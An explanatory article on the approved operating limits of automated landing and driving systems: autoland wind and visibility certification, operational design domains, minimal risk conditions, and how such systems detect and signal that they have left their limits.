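# Operating limits of automated landing and driving systems, and how a system should signal that conditions exceed them

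## What operating limits are, and why a system can cross them unnoticed

Automated landing systems fly an aircraft down to the runway and through touchdown without a pilot moving the controls. Automated driving systems steer, brake and accelerate a road vehicle. Authorities approve both only for stated conditions, such as a maximum crosswind, a minimum visibility, a kind of road or a top speed. These conditions make up the system's envelope. The manufacturer has produced evidence that the system performs safely within its envelope. There is no such evidence for conditions outside it, though the system will not necessarily fail there.

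An aircraft or a car can reach or exceed its operating limits while every component is working. In *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation* (2011), Captain Christian Norden of Airbus described an Airbus A340-500 whose crew practised an automatic landing at New York's JFK airport in good visibility. The crosswind limit for automatic landing on that type was then 23 knots, measured at right angles to the runway. At 500 feet the crosswind was about 22 knots. The aircraft was also flying 23 knots faster than its intended approach speed, and something outside it slightly disturbed the radio beam that marks the runway centreline. The aircraft touched down on its left wheels, veered left and struck two runway edge lights. The crew applied full right rudder and disconnected the autopilot three seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft taxied to the gate with scraped paint. Norden reports no fault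 in the landing system and attributes the incident to a crosswind around the maximum, combined with the unsettled approach and the disturbed beam.

A car's driver-assistance system can also exceed its limits unnoticed in fog. Suppose it is holding its lane on a motorway at 110 km/h when the road dips into a fog bank and visibility falls to 60 metres. The cameras still deliver pictures and the nearest lane markings are still sharp, so the steering looks normal. But at that speed, braking at 5 m/s², the car needs more than 90 metres to stop, and a stationary lorry would come into view only 60 metres ahead. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose forum writes vehicle rules for much of the world, acknowledges in the introduction to its driver-assistance rules, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), that such a system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions"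 and that the driver has to compensate. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

### The terms

Autoland flies an aircraft's final approach and touchdown without control inputs from the pilot. It follows two radio beams from the airport, the localiser for the runway centreline and the glide slope for the descent. Norden counts an autoland as complete only once the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed after touchdown.

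The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, summarised in its *SAE J3016 visual chart* (2021). At Level 2, the system assists the driver by controlling both steering and speed, but the driver remains responsible and must watch the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task, and engineers call it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 ADS can prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 ADS must handle the situation without human help when it cannot continue, and a Level 5 ADS would drive wherever and whenever a human could. The levels describe intended roles, not what people actually do, so an inattentive driver at Level 2 is still the driver under ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

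A driving system's envelope is called its operational design domain (ODD). SAE defines it as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including weather, geography, time of day and features of the road or traffic. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of a system limited to motorways, with no pedestrians present and a maximum speed of 60 km/h.

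An ODD exit is the moment when conditions stop meeting the ODD. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) explain that either an ODD exit or a failure in the system itself calls for a fallback. In a fallback, either a human takes over or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC), which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. UN drafting papers from 2026, collected by the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, use the phrase "mitigated risk condition" instead. The right kind of stop depends on the vehicle and the problem. In *Minimal risk condition*, a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and slow gently, while a low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward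 lidar (a laser sensor) might halt at once. Brettin and colleagues stress that a vehicle in an MRC may still pose more risk than people are willing to accept.

Aviation had operating limits for automation long before the term ODD was in use. Norden dates the first fully automatic landing of a commercial aircraft with passengers to 9 January 1969, when a Caravelle III on a French domestic service landed at Paris-Orly. Airline crew manuals still give autoland limits as figures and notes. The term ODD came from driving automation, where SAE added it to its standard in 2016. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency adapted SAE's definition in its 2024 guidance on machine-learning components. These components have limits that come from their training data, which a crosswind figure in a manual does not capture.

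### Written limits, safe region, measured conditions, true conditions

People use "the limits" loosely for several things that can differ from one another. The *written limits* are the conditions stated in the approval or the manual. The *safe region* is the set of conditions in which the system would perform safely, and nobody knows its exact boundaries. The *measured conditions* are what the sensors or a weather report show at a particular moment. The *true conditions* are those the aircraft or car is actually in.

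To check whether a system has left its operating limits, a monitor or pilot compares the measured conditions with the written limits. But safety depends on whether the true conditions are within the safe region. The check is a good guide to safety only if the measurements stay close to the true conditions and the written limits lie wholly inside the safe region. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

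Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw part of this as nested regions. The outermost region, W, holds everything the system could possibly meet. Inside W lies C, the ODD. Inside C lies M, the part of the ODD that a machine-learning model covers after training, and M has gaps in it, labelled B, where the learning went wrong. Their example is a traffic-sign detector built for the European market:

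- A Chinese traffic sign falls outside C.
- A rare sign that appears in only a few training images may fall inside C but outside M.
- A sign that the model never learned, because the developers chose training settings for the best overall score, falls in a gap B.

The rare sign and the unlearned sign are the difficult cases. The vehicle is on a permitted road, in permitted weather, at a permitted speed, so a check against the written ODD passes. The system still fails because part of *L* lies outside *S*. Detecting this requires a different test, which compares the incoming data with the model's training data. Engineers call data that fails this comparison out-of-distribution input.

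The picture leaves out measurement error, because every point in it stands for an actual condition. The JFK landing shows why that matters. Three minutes before touchdown, the control tower gave the surface wind as 18 knots from 340°, while the airport's weather report gave 23 knots from 320°, gusting to 28. For a runway pointing to roughly 040°, the crosswind component was about 16 knots by the tower's figures and about 22 by the weather report's, with gusts of about 27. The landing was therefore comfortably inside the 23-knot limit, just inside it or beyond it, depending on which report the crew used and whether they counted gusts. Software can introduce the same kind of error. Hodge and colleagues mention a module that calculates the outside temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

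Sometimes no instrument measures the condition that fails. In November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 approached Munich with a cloud base of 300 feet. According to Code7700's *Case Study SIA 327*, the airline's manual recommended an autoland in such weather. The captain chose one but did not tell the controllers. They were using procedures for ordinary instrument approaches, so they cleared another aircraft to depart, and it briefly blocked the localiser signal. As AVweb reported in *Autoland Runway Excursion Blamed On Pilots*, the 777 banked left, landed on its left main wheels, ran off the left side of the runway, crossed back and stopped in the grass on the right. Nobody was hurt. German investigators concluded that the aircraft had performed as designed, and blamed the pilots. The autoland needed an undisturbed signal, but the aircraft could not detect whether the tower was protecting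 it. Norden had warned a few months earlier that unless the airport has its low-visibility procedures in force, crews should treat even the best-equipped runway as a basic one.

A system can also appear to have left its limits while it is still inside them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows for this in automated valet parking, where a car parks itself in a garage or car park. If the car "only appears to leave the ODD", for example because of a temporary positioning error, and then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue without going to an MRC. A false exit does less harm than a missed one, but each needless stop blocks a lane or a ramp.

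Written limits can also be narrower than the safe region, usually on purpose. An anonymous pilot in the forum thread *Autoland crosswind survey* put the autoland crosswind limit of the Avro RJ, a regional jet, at about 15 knots and recalled that the manufacturer had demonstrated about 30. This is one pilot's recollection, but the pattern is plausible. Where such a margin exists, a crew can cross the limit many times without anything going wrong and learn little about where the safe region ends.

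Finally, the person checking may be wrong about the written limit. NLR (2006), the Dutch aerospace laboratory, describes a manually flown landing in which the first officer took out the manual and the captain, confident that the crosswind limit was 20 knots, signalled to put it away. The limit for a wet runway in that visibility was 10 knots, and the aircraft went out of control after touchdown. Even someone who reads the manual correctly may not be able to tell whether a number in it is a binding limit. British investigators at the AAIB examined a difficult crosswind landing by a Let L-410, a small twin-engined airliner, in which witnesses saw a wingtip come within about a metre of the runway. The flight manual listed 19.4 knots, the strongest crosswind the manufacturer had demonstrated, under "Performance Limitations", but the operator did not apply it as a limit.

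### Who has to notice

Responsibility for catching an exit falls on different parties, and the difference does not follow how capable the automation is.

| System | Who must notice that conditions exceed the limits | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner autoland | The crew | They do not begin the autoland, or they take over |
| Driver assistance (Level 2) | The driver, with partial help from the system | The driver, already responsible, drives unaided |
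| ADS, Level 3 | The system | It asks a human to take over, and seeks an MRC if nobody does |
| ADS, Level 4 | The system | It seeks an MRC by itself |
| Emergency landing function activated by a passenger | Nobody on board | The system lands the aircraft at an airport it selects |

An airliner monitors some of its own guidance. At Singapore, in another of Norden's cases, the localiser signal swung far off for about ten seconds, a red warning lit at around 200 feet, and the crew landed by hand. The crew has to check most of the other conditions, and some are obscure. Besides wind, Norden lists the airfield's altitude, the runway's slope and the glide slope's angle. A few Airbus aircraft at the time carried navigation units with out-of-date tables of magnetic variation, the difference between magnetic and true north. Where the tables were wrong by more than two or three degrees, autoland kept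 to the centreline noticeably worse, so Airbus published a yearly list of airports where crews with those units could not use autoland. A crew could not have worked this out from the weather or the view ahead and had to have read the list.

Drivers get no such briefing before each trip, and the rules protect them only partly. UNECE requires a driver-assistance system to "aim to detect" its boundaries, wording it reserves for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. A manufacturer may declare a boundary that the system cannot detect, if it documents this and satisfies the approval authority that safety does not suffer. A system is defined as being in "active mode" when it "considers itself to be within its system boundaries" and is providing assistance. Because this definition depends on the conditions the system measures, a car can meet it while driving in fog that the system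 has not detected.

Under the European rules set out in *Automated vehicles* (2026), an ADS must itself recognise the limits of its ODD and its own malfunctions. According to SAE's chart, Level 3 and 4 features "will not operate unless all required conditions are met", which, taken literally, assumes perfect detection. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which works through the example of automated trucks running between freight hubs, instead assumes that ODD exits are inevitable on open roads. A manufacturer then has to show separately that the truck classifies the conditions correctly, recognises the resulting exit, and responds with a manoeuvre that ends in an MRC. Brettin and colleagues note, however, that SAE's text allows an ADS to run briefly outside its ODD after a sudden change, such as bad weather or obscured lane lines, without necessarily counting this as an exit.

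Late detection is a problem because the fallback may work only within the same limits. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated vehicle that stops at a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection drops halfway, the operator loses control of the vehicle, and the automated driving system cannot carry out a proper stopping manoeuvre because it is already outside the conditions its designers planned for. They propose restricting the operational design domain to places where the vehicle can still bring itself to an adequate minimal risk condition.

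An emergency landing function has no such fallback. Garmin's Autoland for small aircraft, which the US regulator first certified in 2020, lets a passenger start an automatic landing by pressing a button if the pilot collapses. It cannot pull over as a car can, or rely on the passenger to judge a crosswind. It can look for an airport within reach that has suitable wind and a suitable runway, but if there is none, it still has to land.

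## How wind and visibility limits for automatic landing are set

An autoland crosswind limit, such as the A340-500's 23 knots, is based on statistical evidence. The manufacturer simulates a very large number of landings in varied conditions and flies about a hundred real ones to check the simulation. It must show that the aircraft would very rarely touch down in the wrong place, too hard or badly tilted. The authority then approves the system for the conditions this evidence covers, and the manufacturer writes them into the flight manual.

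The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes its requirements as certification specifications for all-weather operations (CS-AWO). The main one for automatic landing limits is *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers the same subject in a May 2026 circular, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*. The circular is guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another method, but most of its numbers match the European ones.

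Both authorities require an automatic landing to be at least as safe as a manual one. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022), a manufacturer cannot meet this standard by averaging the risk of automatic landings over all landings. Even if a fleet makes only one landing in a hundred automatically, those automatic landings must meet the standard by themselves.

### Simulating the landings

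The manufacturer first chooses which factors to vary in the assessment. EASA requires at least the flap setting, the centre of gravity, the landing weight, the wind (with turbulence and wind shear), the characteristics of the guidance signal and the tolerances of the aircraft's own equipment. The manufacturer also has to consider the airport's elevation and temperature, the slope of the runway and the shape of the ground before it. The FAA adds variations in approach speed. Airbus (2023) describes the number of parameters as very high, and completes the full assessment in a simulator after validating the simulator with flight tests.

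The ground before the runway matters because autoland systems commonly use a radio altimeter, which measures height above whatever is directly below, to time the flare, the nose-up movement that slows the descent just before touchdown. If the runway stands behind a sea wall, the measured height drops suddenly as the aircraft crosses the wall. Both authorities therefore list a 6-metre sea wall among the profiles to examine, along with a hilltop runway and a runway with a 0.8% slope. Runway elevation matters because air is thinner at higher elevations, so the aircraft moves faster over the ground at the same indicated airspeed.

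For each simulated landing, the computer draws a value for every variable from a probability distribution and then flies the approach. Engineers call this a Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a scatter of touchdown points, descent rates and bank angles, which the manufacturer compares with EASA's permitted probabilities:

| Outcome | All variables vary as expected | One variable stays at its worst value |
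|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m beyond the start of the runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in a million (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load above the structure's limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wingtip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

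Most of these outcomes are not in themselves accidents. The 21-metre figure is based on a runway 45 metres wide, so a wheel at that distance still has about 1.5 metres of runway beside it.

The sideways requirement is demanding. Suppose an aircraft's outer wheels are 6 metres from its centreline, so that it can land up to 15 metres to either side of the runway centreline. If its touchdowns follow a bell curve around the runway centreline, their standard deviation can be no more than about 3.1 metres to keep the chance of landing too far out to 1 in a million. If a stronger crosswind then shifts the average touchdown 3 metres to one side without widening the scatter, that chance rises to about 45 in a million. A few extra knots can therefore push the risk above the limit, even though a typical landing in that wind would look only slightly off-centre.

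If a landing system misses a probability target, the manufacturer can improve the system or restrict the variable that causes the miss. EASA requires a limitation wherever one is needed to meet the targets.

### Average risk and risk at the limit

The table has two columns because a system can have an acceptable average risk but still be too risky in some conditions. For example, the chance of touching down too far to the side might be 0.01 in a million for 99 landings out of 100, and 50 in a million for the remaining landing, which is at maximum weight. The average is about 0.5 in a million, which passes. But the risk at maximum weight is five times the 10 in a million allowed when one variable stays at its worst value. The system fails that test, and the manufacturer has to change the system or lower the permitted weight.

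EASA treats wind differently. When wind is the variable at its worst value, the permitted probability is the average figure "factored by the cumulative probability of reported wind", taken from a chart of how often landing aircraft meet winds of each strength. EASA does not spell out the arithmetic, but division is the sensible reading. If the wind reaches the limit in one landing in a hundred, dividing 1 in a million by 0.01 gives 1 in 10,000. Landings in that wind would then add no more than 1 in a million to the overall risk. Multiplying would give 1 in 100 million, which would make the requirement strictest in the hardest conditions. If division is right, a crew landing at the wind limit in this example may face a hundred times the average permitted risk even though everyone has followed the rules.

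The same issue arises with a particular airport. The average figures cover all the runways where an aircraft might operate, but a specific runway has a known, fixed slope, elevation and guidance signal. EASA therefore allows the manufacturer to use the "worst value" column to judge performance there.

Neither authority lets a manufacturer excuse poor performance during certain guidance faults by arguing that the faults are rare. Some airports guide aircraft with corrected satellite positions instead of the older radio beams, and a satellite fault can introduce an undetected error. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.115 Performance demonstration* requires the aircraft to meet the "worst value" probabilities for any size of such error, while the other variables vary as usual. The manufacturer may not multiply the result by the small chance that the satellite fails, but it may take credit for the chance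 that the ground station detects the fault.

### The simulated wind

The wind limit depends partly on how the simulator models wind. The FAA offers three wind models, A, B and C, and a manufacturer may use any of them or propose another. Each FAA model combines a steady wind, a change of wind speed with height (wind shear), and turbulence.

In Model B, the computer draws the steady wind from a chart based on about 2,000 reports from UK airlines' worldwide operations. It then calculates the wind at each height with a formula:

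*u* = *U* × (0.57 + 0.43 log₁₀ *z*)

*U* is the steady wind at 10 metres above the ground and *u* is the wind at a height of *z* metres. If the wind at 10 metres is 20 knots, the formula gives about 30 knots at 150 metres (roughly 500 feet) and 11 knots at 1 metre. An aircraft descending through a crosswind like this has to keep adjusting its heading as the wind weakens.

Model B adds turbulence as random variation around the steady wind. The standard deviation in each horizontal direction is 15% of the steady wind speed, or 3 knots in a 20-knot wind. The model also specifies how quickly the variation changes over distance, because the aircraft responds differently to a brief gust than to a sustained one. The FAA asks manufacturers who use Model B to investigate severe wind shear separately, using records of known cases.

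For a 20-knot wind, the standard deviation of the vertical turbulence is about 2.1 knots in Model A but 1.25 knots in Model C. Model C is newer and came from tests in which pilots flew simulators using a head-up display, which projects guidance into the pilot's view of the outside. In those tests, the gentler values were more representative of normal wind on low-visibility approaches. The FAA considers Model C more suitable for certifying such displays but does not forbid its use for autoland. Two manufacturers could therefore test equally good systems with different models and arrive at different limits.

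The chart behind Model B is also based on only about 2,000 reports. That is enough to show how common a 15-knot crosswind is, but it provides very little information about winds that occur once in 10,000 landings. Those rare winds can account for much of a risk measured in millionths. A firm wind limit reduces this problem by excluding the strongest winds, as long as crews observe it.

### Checking the simulation in flight

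A manufacturer typically flies about 100 test landings to check the simulation. Engineers compare the recorded flight path, speed, descent rate and touchdown point with the simulator's predictions for the same conditions. The flights alone are too few to show that the probability of a bad touchdown is as low as 1 in a million. If all 100 landings go well, they show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing a 1-in-a-million rate from test landings alone would take about three million of them without a bad touchdown.

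Ideally, some of these flights take place in the full steady wind for which the manufacturer wants approval. But strong winds do not arrive on schedule, so EASA may accept four landings in at least 80% of that wind. A 25-knot crosswind limit could therefore rest on four landings in a steady 20 knots, plus a simulation of the rest. EASA attaches conditions:

- The four landings must show that the system had control movement and performance to spare.
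- The simulation must match them well.
- The aircraft's weight and balance must be close to the most demanding combination.
- The simulation must still show a margin at the full limit.

The FAA has a similar 80% rule and expects the manufacturer to make its best effort to find the full wind.

Both authorities permit a similar extrapolation for airport elevation, but allow less of it at higher airports. With simulation, test landings at 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000 feet, while test landings at 9,000 feet can support approval only up to 10,000 feet. From 11,000 feet upwards, simulation cannot extend approval above the elevation of the test landings.

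The manufacturer also tests some errors that crews can reasonably be expected to make. EASA's examples are an approach 5 knots too slow and one 10 knots too fast. The A340-500 at JFK was 23 knots too fast, well outside the range these tests cover. Crews should therefore not rely on a crosswind limit if they fly the rest of the approach outside that range.

### Visibility, and who can catch a failure

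Fog mainly affects the crew, who can no longer see when the aircraft is drifting off the runway. It has little effect on the radio beams or the spread of touchdown points. Visibility limits therefore depend mainly on what happens when the system fails or performs badly, and on whether a pilot could correct the problem.

Authorities express visibility limits with two figures. The decision height is the height at which the pilot must abandon the approach unless the required lights or markings are in view. The runway visual range is roughly how far a pilot on the runway could see along it. In Category II operations, the decision height is at least 100 feet but below 200, and the runway visual range is at least 300 metres. Category III covers lower values, including landings with no decision height.

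How low an aircraft may go depends largely on its redundancy. If a *fail-passive* system fails, the aircraft does not swerve or pitch, but the automatic landing may end, and the pilot then has to land by hand or climb away. A *fail-operational* system can complete the landing after any single failure below a set height, called the alert height. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew abandons the approach. Below it, the crew does not need to see the runway to land safely after one failure. For these systems, the FAA requires the probability of losing the whole system below 200 feet to be no more than 1 in 10 million with a warning and 1 in a billion without one.

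EASA's CS AWO.A.ALS.114, which appears alongside *CS AWO.A.ALS.113 General* (2022) on the contents of the flight manual, allows a manufacturer to publish higher wind limits than the simulations support, but only for decision heights of 200 feet or more. The manufacturer must show that the crew can rely on the view outside to detect unsatisfactory performance. The system must also cope without that view in at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 knots of crosswind and 10 knots of tailwind.

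So the same aircraft, with the same software, might have a 15-knot crosswind limit in thick fog and a higher one under a 300-foot cloud base. The second limit can be higher because a pilot who sees the runway at 200 feet has about 16 seconds before touchdown, at a typical approach speed, to notice a drift and take over. The 25/15/10 minimum stops a manufacturer from relying on pilots to make up for a system that can barely handle wind.

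A published limit therefore describes the automation together with whoever can catch its failures. For head-up displays, which pilots follow while flying by hand, EASA accepts a test of 80 simulator approaches in limiting winds from eight directions when wind is the most critical factor. The pilots may abandon up to 20% of the approaches. That would be a poor result for a system with nobody to supervise it, but here the pilot recognises a bad approach and climbs away. Likewise, the higher limits under CS AWO.A.ALS.114 would have no basis in an aircraft whose only conscious occupant is a passenger.

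### What goes into the flight manual

EASA requires the flight manual to state the approved limits, the procedures and approach speeds, the minimum equipment, the kind of guidance signal the approval is based on, and the relevant runway conditions. Airlines can use this material to seek their own approval for low-visibility operations, according to Airbus' seminar slides, *ICAO WACAF Workshop LVO*.

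Certifying the aircraft does not give an airline that approval. The FAA's sample text states that meeting the technical standard "does not constitute operational approval for Category III use". The FAA also discourages new cockpit displays from showing "CAT III" as a status, because the crew, the airline or the runway may not qualify even when the aircraft does. A neutral label such as "LAND 3" refers only to the equipment.

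The FAA puts wind figures in two sections. The limitations section lists the values used in the statistical analysis, which apply when the crew relies on autoland to land in low visibility. The normal operations section lists the strongest winds the manufacturer met in test flights, labeled "Demonstrated Wind Component(s)".

A pilot needs the headings on the sample pages to tell whether a wind figure is a limit or a record of test conditions. One page lists maximum winds "when landing weather minima are predicated on autoland operations", meaning that the permitted visibility depends on using autoland. Its crosswind maximum is 5 knots, which looks like a misprint, since the FAA elsewhere gives 15 knots as a typical minimum for testing. The same page allows glide slopes between 2.5 and 3.25 degrees and flap settings of 20 or 30 but not 25, and it requires the display to show LAND 2 or LAND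 3. Another sample lists a 24-knot crosswind as a condition in which the manufacturer demonstrated autoland in clear weather.

### Demonstrated and limiting crosswinds

Most published crosswind figures for manual landings are records of tests. The Flight Safety Foundation (2000) defines the maximum demonstrated crosswind as the strongest crosswind the manufacturer encountered and documented in flight tests. This figure becomes a limit only if the test pilots judge that the aircraft could not safely handle a stronger crosswind.

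According to van Es (2006) in *Crosswind Certification*, the rules require surprisingly little. The manufacturer must demonstrate a crosswind of at least 20 knots or 20% of the stalling speed in the landing configuration, whichever is higher, but need not exceed 25 knots. The FAA's test guide calls for three take-offs and three landings on a dry runway, after which a pilot judges whether the aircraft was controllable without exceptional skill. Demonstrated values averaged 30 knots across the aircraft van Es compared and showed no clear trend over forty years. They varied partly because of chance differences in the weather during the test period.

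The Boeing 737-400's manual, for example, gave a demonstrated crosswind of 35 knots and stated that this was not limiting on a dry runway with all engines working. Van Es points out that the aircraft does have a limit, but the tests did not find it. Unusually, the Fokker 70 had a firm limit, because it needed so much aileron, the control that keeps the wings level, just before touchdown.

A wind speed recorded in testing can become a limit after later experience. After a landing incident in February 2020, the FAA required the manuals of the Gulfstream G500 and G600 business jets to limit the crosswind for landing and to raise the normal approach speeds, taking both steady wind and gusts into account.

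Autoland crosswind limits are usually lower than the figures demonstrated for manual landings. The main reason, according to van Es, is that autoland is meant mostly for low visibility and so doesn't need high crosswind limits. Certification is also slow and costly, so manufacturers have little reason to prove a higher figure. A lower limit therefore often doesn't mean that the automation flies worse. The Boeing 767-400 has a certified autoland crosswind limit of 25 knots, yet it landed automatically in 40 knots during tests. The Fokker 100 has the same limit and managed 38 knots, including gusts. These figures fit the Avro RJ pilot's recollection, but they do not show that a 767 could land in 40 knots with a failure rate of 1 in a million. Even a hundred successful landings would be too few to show that.

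Limits on other airliners fall in a similar range. *Perfect landing in blinding weather* (Thomas, 2019) gives limits for the Boeing 747-400 of 25 knots of headwind, 25 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind. FlyByWire, a project that builds the Airbus A320 for flight simulators, lists 30 knots of headwind, 20 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind for that aircraft. FlyByWire is a weaker source than an airline's manual, and the limits can differ between versions of the same aircraft.

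Van Es writes that an autoland crosswind is always a limit, but the FAA currently imposes no wind limitation on the landing system unless the system behaves unacceptably. Crews who rely on autoland in low visibility may still have to stay within the certified values. In clear weather, whether a crew may exceed those values depends on the exact wording of its manual.

### The crosswind formula and the problem of gusts

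To compare a wind report with a limit, a pilot needs the part of the wind that blows across the runway:

crosswind component = wind speed × sin(angle between the wind and the runway)

The crosswind component is the wind speed multiplied by the sine of the angle between the wind and the runway, and the headwind component uses the cosine. If the wind is 40 degrees off the runway at 20 knots, gusting to 30, the crosswind is 12.9 knots in the steady wind and 19.3 knots in the gusts. A 15-knot limit would therefore permit the landing only if gusts are not counted. If the wind shifts to 50 degrees off the runway, the steady crosswind alone rises to 15.3 knots, which exceeds the limit.

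Many manuals have not specified whether the wind limit includes gusts. Van Es found that the certification rules for manual landings were also unclear on this, and that only Airbus stated a gust value with its certified crosswind. He describes one manufacturer that took the crosswind from the aircraft's own navigation data and another that used the average wind reported by the tower. The second manufacturer's published figure for one of its aircraft would have been at least 10 knots higher if it had used the first manufacturer's method.

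EASA's autoland guidance also leaves room for choice. It allows three ways of calculating the steady wind in a test landing. Consider a landing with the wind straight across the runway at 20 knots, gusting to 30, and assume that the aircraft's instruments record the same values as the tower:

- The average recorded around touchdown gives 20 knots, although the manufacturer can claim more if the gusts were stronger than those in the simulation.
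- The average plus half the gust, as reported by air traffic control, gives 25 knots if "gust" means the 10-knot increase.
- The average plus the strongest recorded gust gives 30 knots.

All three count as the "steady state wind limit value", so one landing can support quite different figures.

Comparing only the steady wind with an autoland limit is reasonable if the real air is no rougher than the simulated air. The simulation already adds turbulence to the steady wind, so counting gusts would include them twice. In Model B, a 20-knot wind has a standard deviation of 3 knots, so the simulated wind would reach 30 knots only about 0.04% of the time. A report of 20 knots gusting to 30 is therefore a sign that conditions may be rougher than those used to set the limit, although the reported gust strength also depends on how the airport measures and averages the wind. Counting the gusts is the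 safer choice in that case.

In *Aeroplane Operations in Crosswind Conditions* (2014), EASA encouraged manufacturers to specify whether their demonstrated crosswinds include gusts, after a survey found that many pilots did not understand how manufacturers determine these figures. It also encouraged airlines to consider including gusts in their own limits. Most of the airlines that van Es surveyed already did so, and all of them lowered their crosswind limits for wet or contaminated runways. Those reductions have a weaker basis than the dry-runway figures. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Crosswind Landings* (2000), recommended maximums for contaminated runways usually come from calculations, adjusted cautiously for experience. Its typical values fall from 35 knots where braking is good to 15 knots where it is poor. Van Es warns that simulators often model the ground too crudely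 to give reliable limits for such runways, and that the errors are mostly optimistic.

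## How the conditions for automated driving are specified and approved

An autoland approval specifies perhaps a dozen figures and settings, such as wind, visibility, glide slope and flap position. A car meets far more kinds of conditions, including road works, cyclists, worn lane markings, tunnels and low sun. The manufacturer of an automated driving system (ADS) decides which of these its system will handle and lists them as the operational design domain (ODD). An authority then judges whether the manufacturer's evidence covers the whole ODD.

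### How an ODD is written

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually known as ISO 34503, gives manufacturers of Level 3 and Level 4 systems a shared list of conditions. It sorts these conditions, which it calls attributes, into three classes:

- **Scenery** is everything fixed in place, such as roads, junctions, signs and road works. A traffic light counts as scenery even though it changes colour, as does a bridge that opens for ships.
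- **Environmental conditions** are the weather, particles in the air, light and the vehicle's data connection.
- **Dynamic elements** are the things that move, including other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

Each class is divided into finer attributes. Under scenery, for example, "drivable area" includes lane specification, which in turn includes lane markings that may be clear, blurred, temporary or absent. The manufacturer has to give an objective measurement for each attribute it uses, so "light rain" is too vague, but "less than 2.5 mm of rain per hour" is acceptable.

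A manufacturer that includes a broad attribute in an ODD also includes everything in that category. An ODD that permits rainfall without stating a limit also permits a cloudburst, and one that permits a zone, such as a port, permits everything in the zone that the manufacturer has not explicitly excluded. This keeps specifications short, but careless wording makes the ODD wider than the manufacturer intended.

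Attributes can also depend on one another or on time. In ISO's examples, one system may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Another may tolerate heavy rain for up to two minutes, so a shorter downpour does not count as an ODD exit.

ISO separates the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions where someone wants to use the vehicle. If a city has snow on 20 days a year and the ODD excludes snow, the operator needs a plan for those days. A city council buying an automated bus service can write its own description of local conditions and compare it with the ODD each manufacturer offers.

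### A motorway feature in the rain

Suppose a manufacturer is specifying a Level 3 feature for motorways. A short ODD might read:

- **Road:** motorways with a central barrier and clear lane markings, excluding road works, toll plazas and tunnels
- **Light:** daylight
- **Weather:** no snow, ice or fog, and less than 7.5 mm of rain per hour
- **Speed:** up to 110 km/h in dry weather, 90 km/h in rain below 2.5 mm per hour, and 60 km/h in heavier rain

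The speeds fall because rain shortens the distance at which the sensors can reliably detect a stopped car, and also makes the road slippery. With invented but plausible figures, and a delay of half a second before braking, the reasoning looks like this:

| Rain per hour | Detection distance | Braking | Permitted speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 m | 5 m/s² | 110 km/h | 109 m |
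| Below 2.5 mm | 95 m | 4 m/s² | 90 km/h | 91 m |
| 2.5 mm to below 7.5 mm | 55 m | 3.5 m/s² | 60 km/h | 48 m |

The stopping distance is 0.5*v* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *a* is the braking.

Separate limits on rain and speed cannot express how the safe speed depends on the rain. If the ODD permitted "rain below 7.5 mm per hour" and "speed up to 110 km/h" independently, the car could drive at 110 km/h in the heaviest permitted rain. It would need 149 metres to stop but could detect an obstacle only 55 metres away. The manufacturer could make separate limits safe by lowering the speed limit to 60 km/h in all weather, but this would slow the car unnecessarily on dry motorways. It could instead exclude rain altogether, but the feature would be unavailable even in light rain.

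On a graph of rain against speed, the safe region in this example is shaped like a staircase. Separate limits on rain and speed always enclose a rectangle, and any rectangle that covers the whole staircase also covers unsafe conditions. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the University of Warwick research group WMG, proposes a related correction to UN guidance. It refers to dependencies between "attributes and their respective values", because the permitted speed depends on how much rain is falling as well as on whether it is raining.

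Writing the dependency into the ODD also lets the system stay within the ODD when conditions change. If light rain starts while the car is travelling at 100 km/h, the car can slow to 90 km/h and continue, as long as it slows down in time.

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature for German motorways, has had linked conditions of this kind. The version Mercedes announced in late 2024 could drive at up to 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle. In January 2026 the German press reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, at least for now.

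### Combinations that nobody listed

An ODD with ten attributes and four possible values for each has 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Experts write rules for the few they expect to matter, and the rest are permitted or excluded by default. The example ODD permits 110 km/h in low sun on a motorway still wet from a shower, because no rain is falling, it is daylight and the lane markings are in good condition. But glare from the wet surface could hide the markings from the cameras. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will list everything a vehicle may encounter.

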